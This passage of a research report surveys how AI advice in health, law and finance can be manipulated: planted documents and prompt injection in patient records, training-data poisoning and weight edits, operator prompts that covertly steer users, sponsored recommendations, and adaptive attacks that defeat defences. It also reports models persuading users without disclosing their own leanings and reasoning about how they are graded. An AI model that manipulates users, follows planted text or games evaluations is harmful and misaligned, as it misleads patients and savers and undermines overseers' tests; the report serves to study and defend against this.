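In another test, the planted text promoted a particular drug for blood pressure. Gemma never recommended the drug without an attack. With one method of attack, it recommended the drug in all 50 answers, as one option among others, and the second model flagged none of them. A patient would have no reason to suspect such an answer, since it named an ordinary blood pressure drug.

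### False statements without hidden instructions

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, tested how models answer medical questions that contain a plausible falsehood but no instruction to the model. They took 10,932 multiple-choice questions and added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Across 11 model set-ups, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, usually to the answer that the false sentence supported.

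The set-ups included commercial models from early 2026, which are newer than most of those in the injection studies. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its right answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 39.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions, at 83.5%, but abandoned 65.0% of its right answers. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 and Claude slightly more resistant and Gemini slightly less. These developers have since released stronger models, which may abandon fewer right answers, but Gemini's result is a reason not to infer this from their higher scores on ordinary questions.

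The effect of a false sentence depended heavily on its supposed source. Models abandoned 18.5% of their right answers when the sentence was presented as a patient's belief, 65.2% when it was a plain statement and 69.5% when it was attributed to a guideline or hospital document. A patient's mistaken belief therefore influences models much less than a false guideline does, at least when the patient states it once and doesn't insist.

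It may have been reasonable to abandon some of the answers. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked 89 of the altered questions and found that the original answer clearly remained correct in only 84% of them. It may also be reasonable for a model that can't look up a guideline to accept a quotation from it. When the researchers gave a supporting sentence for every option, including a true one for the right answer, the models abandoned only 18.7% of their right answers. A web search that returns several conflicting pages may be closer to this version of the test, while pasting in a single document is closer to the version with one false sentence.

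The panel also reviewed 89 answers that models gave after reading a falsehood. Of these, 34 (38.2%) were wrong, relied on the falsehood and could have caused serious harm. This is not an estimate of the rate for all answers, because the share of wrong answers in this sample (75 of 89) was much higher than in the benchmark as a whole.

A larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* also found that models were much more likely to accept false claims in clinical documents. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that the study tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million queries, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, gives lower figures of nine models and over a million queries. The material included real discharge letters to which doctors had added one false recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 invented cases. For each query, the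 researchers recorded whether the model accepted the false claim.

The models accepted the claims about 32% of the time overall, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Dennstädt puts the rate at 46.1% for discharge letters and 8.9% for Reddit. One letter wrongly advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance. Rates ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o to more than 60% for some small models. Most of the models are now old.

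The researchers attribute the difference between letters and Reddit to how the claims were written. That is probably part of the explanation, and it fits Zhou and colleagues' results, but the claims themselves also differed. Many people have debunked common health myths online, so models will have been trained on the corrections, whereas nobody had written about a recommendation that a doctor invented for the study.

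Clumsy persuasion usually made the models less likely to accept false claims. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the researchers added that many people supported a false claim, but rose when they added an endorsement from a senior clinician. Planted text that imitates a routine hospital letter would therefore probably be more effective than text that reads like a sales pitch.

### Clinics that sell what they describe

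Companies have a commercial reason to put misleading text where chatbots will find it. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. They asked questions a worried parent might ask, such as whether stem cells are good for autism. Much stem cell research is promising, but many companies sell unproven treatments and exaggerate what they can do.

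The chatbots gave 5,025 links in answer to 540 queries, and 23.4% of the links were to businesses selling treatments. That is about two of the nine links in an average answer. Only 3.7% were to governments and other public institutions, while 49.1% were to research institutions. The share of links to businesses depended heavily on the chatbot:

| Chatbot | Links to businesses selling treatments |
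|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

These figures count links, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated a clinic's false claims. A chatbot could cite a clinic's page while warning that the treatment is unproven, or repeat its claims from memory and cite nothing. But the differences suggest that developers can largely avoid such sources if they want to. Jeremy Snyder, who led the study, advises people to consider the motives of whoever is behind a link.

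Some companies seem to write pages mainly to appear in searches. Of the links to businesses, 17.3% were to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that has nothing to do with stem cells. The researchers hadn't asked about this therapy, and they believe the clinics wrote about stem cells to attract people searching for stem cell treatments. This can work without hidden instructions, and the pages may not even contain a false statement.

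### How often people meet planted text

The laboratory figures all start from a model that already has the planted text in front of it. Lee, Jang and Choi state this openly, calling their result the probability of harm given that the model has retrieved a bad document. The risk to someone asking a question also depends on how often that happens:

P(harm from a planted document) = P(model retrieves one) × P(harm, given that it does)

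Suppose a chatbot retrieves a planted document for one health question in 10,000 and gives severely harmful advice in 30% of those cases. The overall rate would be 3 in 100,000 questions, far below ordinary error rates in medical tests. None of these studies measured how often chatbots retrieve planted documents, so nobody can calculate the real rate from them.

An average would also hide large differences between questions, because companies and attackers have a reason to plant text about a few subjects, such as expensive treatments for desperate families, but not about most headaches. In answers to the stem-cell questions, chatbots routinely linked to interested parties. This was measured on ordinary web pages, so promotional content is a much better documented problem than hidden instructions, though only for a topic chosen because stem-cell clinics exist.

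### Contracts, court filings and company reports

There is little evidence from law and finance, though the opportunity to plant text is obvious. A landlord writes the tenancy agreement, an opponent writes the filing and a company writes its own annual report, and each has an interest in what the reader concludes. All the experiments above used medical material, so it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to a contract.

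In finance, the closest evidence comes from a simulated market built by Ross, So and colleagues, where misleading commentary distorted prices even without hidden instructions. However, the researchers gave the commentary to every model, which would be hard for an attacker to do in a real market.

In law, Suttle and Lillis found that language models acting as judges could favour the better advocate even when they read arguments from both sides. In the medical benchmark, a single false claim overturned nearly three times as many correct answers as a set of competing claims did, so a tenant who pastes in only the landlord's letter could well be at greater risk of bad advice than one who pastes in the full case file.

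Invented court cases are another possible source of false content, since a model may read an opponent's filing that cites one. An invented case is easier to check than a false medical guideline, because a model with access to a legal database can look it up. A landlord's misleading account of what happened is much harder to check.

### Defences

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt that some of the material may be false. Zhou and colleagues tried this on three models, and the share of right answers the models abandoned fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, but most of the problem remained. Letting the model search for evidence worked much better for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a set of very hard questions, search cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share was still 40.7% with search.

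HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes another proposal, from Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko of the University of Cambridge. They suggest training a model on false health claims under controlled conditions, with a prompt that explicitly asks for misinformation. They hope the model will learn to recognise such claims and resist them when the prompt asks it to be helpful. They offered this as an untested idea in a commentary on the *Lancet Digital Health* study.

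In October 2026, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether several models discussing a case would catch what one model misses. They used two medical multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model act as clinicians and reach a joint decision, and planted one passage in each patient record. Some passages gave the model orders, but most imitated clinical opinion or cited invented evidence. An attack succeeded if it changed a right answer to the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted.

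| System | No defence | Best existing defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Qwen model | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single Llama model | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among agents helped a little with Qwen and made things worse with Llama. Every agent reads the same record, so the planted text can mislead most of them in the same way, and consulting more models about that record is not a reliable safeguard. In MDAgents with Llama, most of a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

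Existing defences mainly look for instructions, so they miss text that persuades without giving any. PromptArmor, the strongest of them on the exam questions, flagged none of the planted text from MedMisBench or MPIB. But after a system had followed a planted passage, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model to check the passage separately against the patient's symptoms and test results, and it rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time.

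Their defence makes this check routine. One model separates the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. Another looks for judgments that support the system's decision. If it finds any, a third step tests all the judgments against the findings alone and removes those that fail, and the system decides again. This costs about $2 per 1,000 records, and in records without planted text it changed only 0.2% of correct answers.

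The defence also removes some good advice. When the record contained a true specialist's note, MDAgents with Qwen answered 98% of the exam questions correctly without the defence and 93% with it. On the hardest set of questions, the defence reduced accuracy from 83% to 52%. The checking model can confirm a note only if it knows enough medicine, but a specialist's opinion is most valuable when the model lacks that knowledge.

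When an attacker could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times, the attack succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases with the defence and 54% to 84% without it. Someone planting a web page for a public chatbot to find could do much the same by asking the chatbot questions and editing the page. The 4% to 7% in the table is therefore a better estimate for attackers who don't test and revise their text.

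Hauke and colleagues instead used a second model to translate Gemma's internal activity into plain English, and a third to check the translation for signs of manipulation. The third model flagged 49 of 50 summaries with missing illnesses, compared with 2 of 50 when working from the summaries alone, and raised one false alarm in 50 clean cases. But it flagged only 7 of the 50 answers in which the drug recommendation had worked. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which a patient or a hospital using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

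Sakib and colleagues' defence relies on the findings in the record being correct, so it can't protect a patient if somebody changes a blood test result. A model or a doctor can reason perfectly from a false result and still recommend the wrong drug. The hospital has to prevent such tampering by controlling who can edit the record.

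## Whether developers, operators and advertisers can turn the advice

Some influences on a model's advice are in place before the conversation starts, in the training data, the system prompt and payments from advertisers. Someone asking about a pension normally sees none of them, whereas people who pressed the model for an answer know that they did, and people who pasted in a landlord's letter know who wrote it.

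### Poisoned training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training models. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens (words or fragments of words) with medical misinformation, and models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that, in one case, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, made up one million of 100 billion tokens and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

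The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. A benchmark score averages over all of medicine, so an attacker who needs to corrupt only one subject can leave it almost unchanged. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines. If poisoning makes a model get two more of those ten wrong, its score falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Good results on general questions are therefore poor evidence that a model is reliable on the few subjects somebody has a reason to corrupt.

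An attack on a current model would probably be harder. If the model were trained on 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 times as much false text, or 200,000 articles, to make up the same share of the training data. These would still cost only about $500, but the attacker would also have to get them past the developer's filters, whereas Alber and colleagues put their text straight into the data.

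They also propose a defence that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five passages it flagged was harmless.

Someone with access to a finished model can change its advice without tampering with the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights (its parameters). The model performed about as well as before on other medical tasks. This matters mostly to a hospital or company that downloads an open model from a source it hasn't checked.

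### Hidden instructions from the operator

An operator can influence advice much more easily, by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and this often works. In the FINTRUST benchmark, most models chose the weaker company more often when a system prompt linked them to that company. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator.

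*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how such instructions affect people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement and rated their initial view from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, whose system prompt secretly told it to argue for one side. For half of these participants, the prompt also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. For the other half, it told the model not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

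In the investment task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two supplements, one of which was more effective but carried more risk of side effects. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started out neutral or leaning towards the favoured option moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. They counted it as reversed if someone who started out leaning the other way crossed the midpoint.

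When the prompt called for manipulation, 316 people's beliefs about the investment strengthened and 328 people's did not, compared with 99 and 489 among those who read the cards. The odds ratio is therefore

(316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

The same calculation for health gives 1.04, which is practically no effect. It would be easy to conclude that people are gullible about money and sensible about their health, but the percentages behind the ratios suggest otherwise:

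| Belief | Cards only | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, strengthened | 16.8% | 41.7% | 49.1% |
| Investment, reversed | 35.2% | 62.3% | 65.1% |
| Supplement, strengthened | 57.7% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Supplement, reversed | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |

The odds ratio of 1.04 for health is weak evidence that health advice is safe from manipulation. Participants' beliefs strengthened more often with the manipulative model in health (58.7%) than in finance (49.1%), but the health odds ratio is low because the cards did nearly as well on their own. The health cards imitated reviews by other users, which participants may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the investment cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may also have limited the effect, and participants did find the model more repetitive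 and less knowledgeable in the health task. The manipulative model still reversed more beliefs about supplements than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 1.42.

The middle column may be the most worrying for someone choosing a chatbot, because in finance a model with a hidden goal and orders not to deceive reversed almost as many beliefs as one told to manipulate. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, where they appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was prompted to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. The counts are rough, because a language model did the counting and its labels matched those of human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. But an operator apparently doesn't need to ask for manipulation to sway users, and an instruction like "Recommend our own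 funds where you can" might be enough.

The participants chose between invented funds with imaginary money, so they had little reason to resist and no way to look the funds up. When they could stake a real bonus of about $1 on their chosen strategy, 62.3% did so after talking to the manipulative model, compared with 52.1% after reading the cards. This difference is much smaller than the one in stated beliefs. The experiments covered only one model, and the results in India differed a good deal from those in the UK and the US.

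### Advertising and the companies' rules

Advertising in chatbots grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February, and by the end of August they were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, which was available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of countries as 83 and says there were only 20,000 advertisers in late August.

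The large companies mostly keep advertisements visibly apart from answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed their documentation in the spring. ChatGPT could show labelled advertisements below its answers to people on the free and Go plans, and Microsoft's Copilot also separated advertisements from the response. Google could place advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews.

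OpenAI states that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that its safeguards help keep advertisements out of sensitive conversations and away from emotionally vulnerable people (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But the conversation affects which advertisements appear. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants over several messages, and an auction then helps decide what to show.

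If OpenAI follows these rules, a patient can ignore a labelled advertisement much as they would on a search page. But the protection depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. OpenAI cites campaigns by WeightWatchers and a wellness brand as successes, so the rules evidently allow advertisements for some health-related products. Users also can't check the promise about answers, because they never see the answer a chatbot without advertisers would have given.

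Other operators may follow different rules, and there is no technical reason to keep payment from influencing the answer. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) lists research proposals that would let it do so. In some, advertisers would bid for a place in the model's summary or for influence over its individual words. In another, they would bid to influence the model's later training, which would leave no separate advertisement to label.

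### An experiment on sponsored recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what could happen if payment did affect the answer. In their study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books as sponsored. They measured how often participants chose a sponsored book and how well participants could identify the sponsored books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

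| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give about 20%, so putting a book first made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to promote it made a very large one. Labels and a warning reduced the rate only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label without realising that the chatbot's whole description was a sales pitch. This is a serious problem for any policy that relies on labels, though it doesn't apply to advertisements that are separate from the answer.

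The chatbots rarely lied outright. They wrote warmly about the sponsored books, matched them to the reader's tastes, and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added caveats. Choosing a sponsored book was more closely associated with weak descriptions of the alternatives than with praise, although the researchers didn't vary these techniques separately. A financial chatbot could do the same by mentioning a cheap index fund in half a sentence, and a saver who checked every statement in its answer might find nothing false.

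Participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered $1 instead. Even after the researchers explained the experiment, only about 5% more of them took the money. Being happy with the choice is most of what matters with a novel, but a saver could be happy for twenty years with a fund that charges too much.

The 61% figure would be a poor estimate of how many savers a chatbot could steer, because people usually take more care over a pension than an e-book and the participants had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere. However, a real advertiser would target people who already had some interest in the product, which could make persuasion more effective.

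*Just Ask for a Table* reports that users defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models by asking for a comparison table, a request of about 30 tokens. A table probably helps because every option gets the same columns, which makes it harder to describe the alternatives badly. It works best for purchases like flights, where the choice depends mostly on price, and it can't show an option that the model leaves out.

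### Leanings from training

A model can also favour one side without anyone paying for it. GPT-5.2's tendency to name Vanguard funds may be an example. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for such leanings, using 220 questions with no agreed answer on subjects such as public policy, moral dilemmas and software. The researchers, who work at Amazon, first made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they presented the model with a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through.

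Two language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that it favoured the side the model had chosen earlier. Let s₁ be the score when the user agrees with the model's side and s₂ the score when the user disagrees. Then

influence of the model's side = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

influence of the user's side = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that always argues for its own side scores +4 both times, which gives 4 and 0. A model that always backs the user scores +4 and −4, which gives 0 and 4.

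On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral and Qwen mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own side. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. All six could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so the differences probably come from how the companies trained them. Every model pushed its own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Perhaps this is because developers test for political bias, while nobody tests for bias in moral advice, as far as Pradhan and colleagues could find.

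Replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when it differed from the model's and 16% of the time when it matched. Of the critical replies, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view of its own. Disclosure ranged from 42% of critical replies for Claude Sonnet 5 to none for Muse Glimmer, with GPT-5.6 Terra at 9%.

The steering was less secret than the 85% figure suggests. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply, so the user could see that it disagreed, though it almost never presented the verdict as its own opinion. A good adviser also criticises a client's plan when it is flawed. Still, it is worrying that two people with the same problem could get opposite advice from two chatbots and each take the answer for a neutral assessment.

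Pradhan and colleagues also found signs of the leaning inside the three open models. Ministral followed users' political views almost perfectly, but a simple statistical test on its internal activity still identified the side it had chosen with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Pushing the models' internal activity in the opposite direction reversed the advice of two of the three. A model that agrees with its user can therefore still have a leaning that affects its advice in another setting.

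Some questions touched on money or law, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement, but none of the study's five subject areas was personal medical, legal or financial advice. Most questions about tax or eviction have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. A model's leanings matter more when the choice is partly about values, for example whether to keep a guaranteed pension or leave money to one's children. Developers could train in a leaning deliberately, but this study can't show whether a leaning was deliberate or accidental.

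### How much covert persuasion achieves

There is good evidence that language models can persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with champion debaters and professional canvassers over 18,978 conversations. The models were reliably more persuasive, and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations. Their advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match a model limited to replying at human speed and length.

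*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Among the 2,566 people compared, eight weeks of this moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, about as little as campaign advertisements change people's opinion of a candidate. The confidence interval only just reached zero, and the effect did not clearly grow over time. A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much.

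Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This is a fair challenge to predictions that chatbots will transform elections, although successful covert persuasion would be hard for outsiders to detect.

These results are reassuring about political views, but less so about personal decisions. Many people already have an opinion on basic income, and it may rarely come up in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Someone who asks which pension fund to choose has raised the subject themselves, may have no opinion yet, and wants a recommendation. They are more like the people choosing e-books. When a chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books to them, 40.7% chose one, about twice the rate expected by chance. Nobody in these studies made a medical, legal or financial decision with serious consequences, so the size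 of the effect on such decisions is unknown.

### Advisers paid by commission

Human advisers can have the same conflict of interest. An adviser who earns 3% commission on a £100,000 investment makes £3,000 if the client buys and nothing if the client leaves the money alone, even when that is better for the client. UK rules have barred investment advisers from taking commission on new recommendations to ordinary savers since the end of 2012, but mortgage brokers can still earn it from lenders.

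Clients can at least ask brokers who pays them, and some brokers will turn down a commission rather than recommend a bad product. An operator can change the advice to all its customers in an afternoon by editing one system prompt. If the model is also as good at selling products as it is at raising donations, a conflicted chatbot could do more harm than a conflicted broker. But the chatbot is easier to police in one respect, because an inspector with access to the system prompt could read it and run the same conversation with and without a suspect line.

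The conflict also matters more for users who could otherwise get disinterested advice. A person whose alternative is a broker on commission may lose little by asking a chatbot that carries advertisements. A tenant who could have called the housing charity Shelter, which earns nothing from the tenant's decision, has more to lose if the chatbot's operator works for letting agents.

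## What a convincing test of resistance to manipulation contains

Suppose a pension provider wants to put a chatbot on its website, and the seller reports that the chatbot resisted 99% of attempts to manipulate it. That figure could mean very little if the attempts were all old tricks that every developer already blocks, or if they targeted the chatbot's email functions rather than its pension advice. A convincing test has to rule out problems like these.

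### The route and the attacker's reach

A test should state where the manipulation enters and what the attacker can change. Otherwise, people will apply the result to attackers who couldn't do what the test assumed. For example, the attacker in Lee and colleagues' test of medical advice could rewrite the patient's own messages, so the attack's success rate doesn't estimate the risk from a malicious web page. In the MPIB benchmark, Lee, Jang and Choi clearly specify that the attacker controls either the user's message or a retrieved document, and cannot change the system prompt or the model's parameters.

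The attacker's knowledge also matters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can see inside the model, those who can see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only its replies. A clinic that wants a public chatbot to recommend its treatments usually sees only the replies, but if the chatbot runs on an open-weight model, the clinic can download the model and look inside.

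### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed list of attacks, which makes models look safer than they are. Developers know the list, or others like it, and adjust their defences until those attacks fail. A real attacker looks for attacks that aren't on the list. Suppose 100 kinds of attack work on a model and a public list contains 60 of them. A developer who blocks only those 60 can report an attack success rate of zero, while an attacker needs to find only one of the other 40.

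Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that change the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The adaptive attackers all used roughly the same method: they tried an attack, saw how close it came to succeeding and used the result to choose the next one. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

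These attackers had large computing budgets and were trying to extract forbidden content or make models misuse their tools, so the percentages don't apply directly to advice. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. On a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to defences that judge whether text looks suspicious without checking whether the model is still doing the user's task, and to training on attacks that cover too few strategies.

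The evidence most relevant to advice comes from Sakib and colleagues' defence for patient records. It let through several times as many attacks when the attacker could revise the planted passage.

An adaptive test should also state the attacker's budget. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better, while one who keeps repeating a hopeless attack will do worse. A patient attacker might therefore nearly always defeat a chatbot that resisted 99% of attacks in a test.

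### The product people use

A person asking about a pension uses a product that combines the model with a system prompt, a search tool and perhaps a filter on the answers. Testing only the model can make the product look worse than it is. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, and in September it found the same for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how the model handles users' attempts to get round its rules. OpenAI ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products.

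Testing a model in only one setting can also make it look safer than it is in others. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt.

The answer format can also affect a test's result, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found when they compared letter answers with free-text answers in triage tests. They recommend that anyone making a safety claim report how much the result depends on the wording of the question, the answer format and the grader.

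Testing the whole product against planted documents includes checking whether it retrieves them at all, a step that MPIB leaves out. Testers could add a planted document to a private copy of the search index, so that the public is not exposed to it, and then ask ordinary questions.

### Harmful advice and obedience

An attack may change an answer without making it dangerous, so a test should count harmful advice separately. In MPIB, Lee, Jang and Choi instructed MMed-Llama-3-8B, a medical model, to put its system prompt ahead of anything in retrieved documents. The share of answers with at least moderate harm fell from 92.2% to 82.8%, but the share with severe harm rose from 64.1% to 71.9%. The rise is only about five answers out of 64 and could be chance, but a test that reported only the first measure would have missed it.

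A test of resistance to manipulation needs graders to decide which answers are harmful. Two medical experts who independently scored 300 answers for MPIB agreed 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was severely harmful. The automated graders agreed less often on answers to planted documents, so it seems worth paying people to grade at least a sample.

The testers must also make sure that the manipulation hasn't changed the right answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a language model to reword 60 cases without changing the facts, but a physician judged that eight of the new versions had altered the urgency or the content. In a test of manipulation, a mistake like that would lead testers to count sensible answers as failures. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, records whether clinicians designed or assessed the misleading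 prompts and whether those clinicians were from the relevant specialty. The clinicians involved in a test of advice about acid reflux, for example, were not gastroenterologists.

### Whether good evidence still gets through

Because a model could resist manipulation by never changing its answer, a test should also check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

Testers can give the model a mix of true and false corrections, written with similar confidence, and report how often it accepts each kind. This works when the question has a right answer. For hard cases where experts disagree, testers could use Suttle and Lillis' measure of persuadability instead.

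General benchmarks are a weak substitute for testing whether a model still accepts valid corrections. In *When helpfulness backfires*, researchers gave five models requests that misrepresented equivalent drugs, and the models complied with up to 100% of them. Training on such requests made the models refuse more often and didn't lower their general benchmark scores. Those scores are good evidence that the models kept their medical knowledge, but they don't show that the models would still accept a valid correction from a pharmacist.

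Defences can make a model less useful, as Sakib and colleagues found with true specialists' notes. In MPIB, the medical model Meditron-70B wrongly refused 33.6% of harmless questions with a combination of defences, up from 16.0% without them. The same defences hardly affected Qwen-2.5-72B, which refused 3.8% with them and 3.1% without.

### Real users and human advisers

Manipulating the answer doesn't always change what the user does. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' investment task divided imaginary money, but could also stake a real bonus of about $1 on their choice. The manipulative model affected their stated beliefs much more than whether they staked the bonus. Users may also miss manipulation that testers expect them to catch. Physicians who read the manipulated summaries in Hauke and colleagues' study flagged almost none of them. Simulating users with models is cheaper than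 testing with real people, but in the Oxford trial the simulated users predicted real people's behavior poorly.

A test should also put human advisers through the same manipulation. Otherwise, people will treat every failure by the model as a reason to prefer a professional, who might have failed too. Zhou and colleagues found that models gave up most of their right answers when a false statement was attributed to a guideline or hospital document, but nobody knows how many right answers doctors would have given up after reading the same statement.

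Researchers could compare how well doctors and models resist manipulation by giving both the same case file, with the same misleading passage planted in it, and letting both look things up. Chanda and colleagues did something similar when they measured how often physicians followed CORA's wrong answers, although those were unintentional errors and not an attack. To test the effect of conflicts of interest, people posing as clients could visit advisers who earn commission on a product, and researchers could then put the same questions to a chatbot whose system prompt favours that product.

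### Secret tests, outside testers and new versions

If developers can see a test, they may train on it, deliberately or not. OpenAI partly guarded against this with Astra by taking half of the prompts in its fixed tests of rule-breaking from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Lee, Jang and Choi released MPIB without the planted passages, which makes them harder to train on or reuse in a real attack.

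Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's card lists evaluation awareness as one of the limits on its alignment results, and reports that models sometimes reason about how they will be graded. A secret test should therefore look like ordinary use, such as a rambling question about a pension, along with the kind of document savers paste in.

Outside testers matter because developers want good results and can make mistakes in their own favour. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the model. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. Neither case suggests dishonesty, but an outsider who reran the tests would be more likely to notice such problems. A tester chosen and paid by the developer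 is less independent than one hired by a hospital or regulator.

Testers should repeat the whole test whenever the developer releases a new version of the model, and probably also when the operator edits the system prompt or adds a source of documents. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes that a model deployed in a hospital faces new threats through its users, the systems around it and outside data. Testers should retest the old version alongside the new one, because OpenAI warns that changes in its graders and data make scores from different system cards hard to compare.

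### What developers publish

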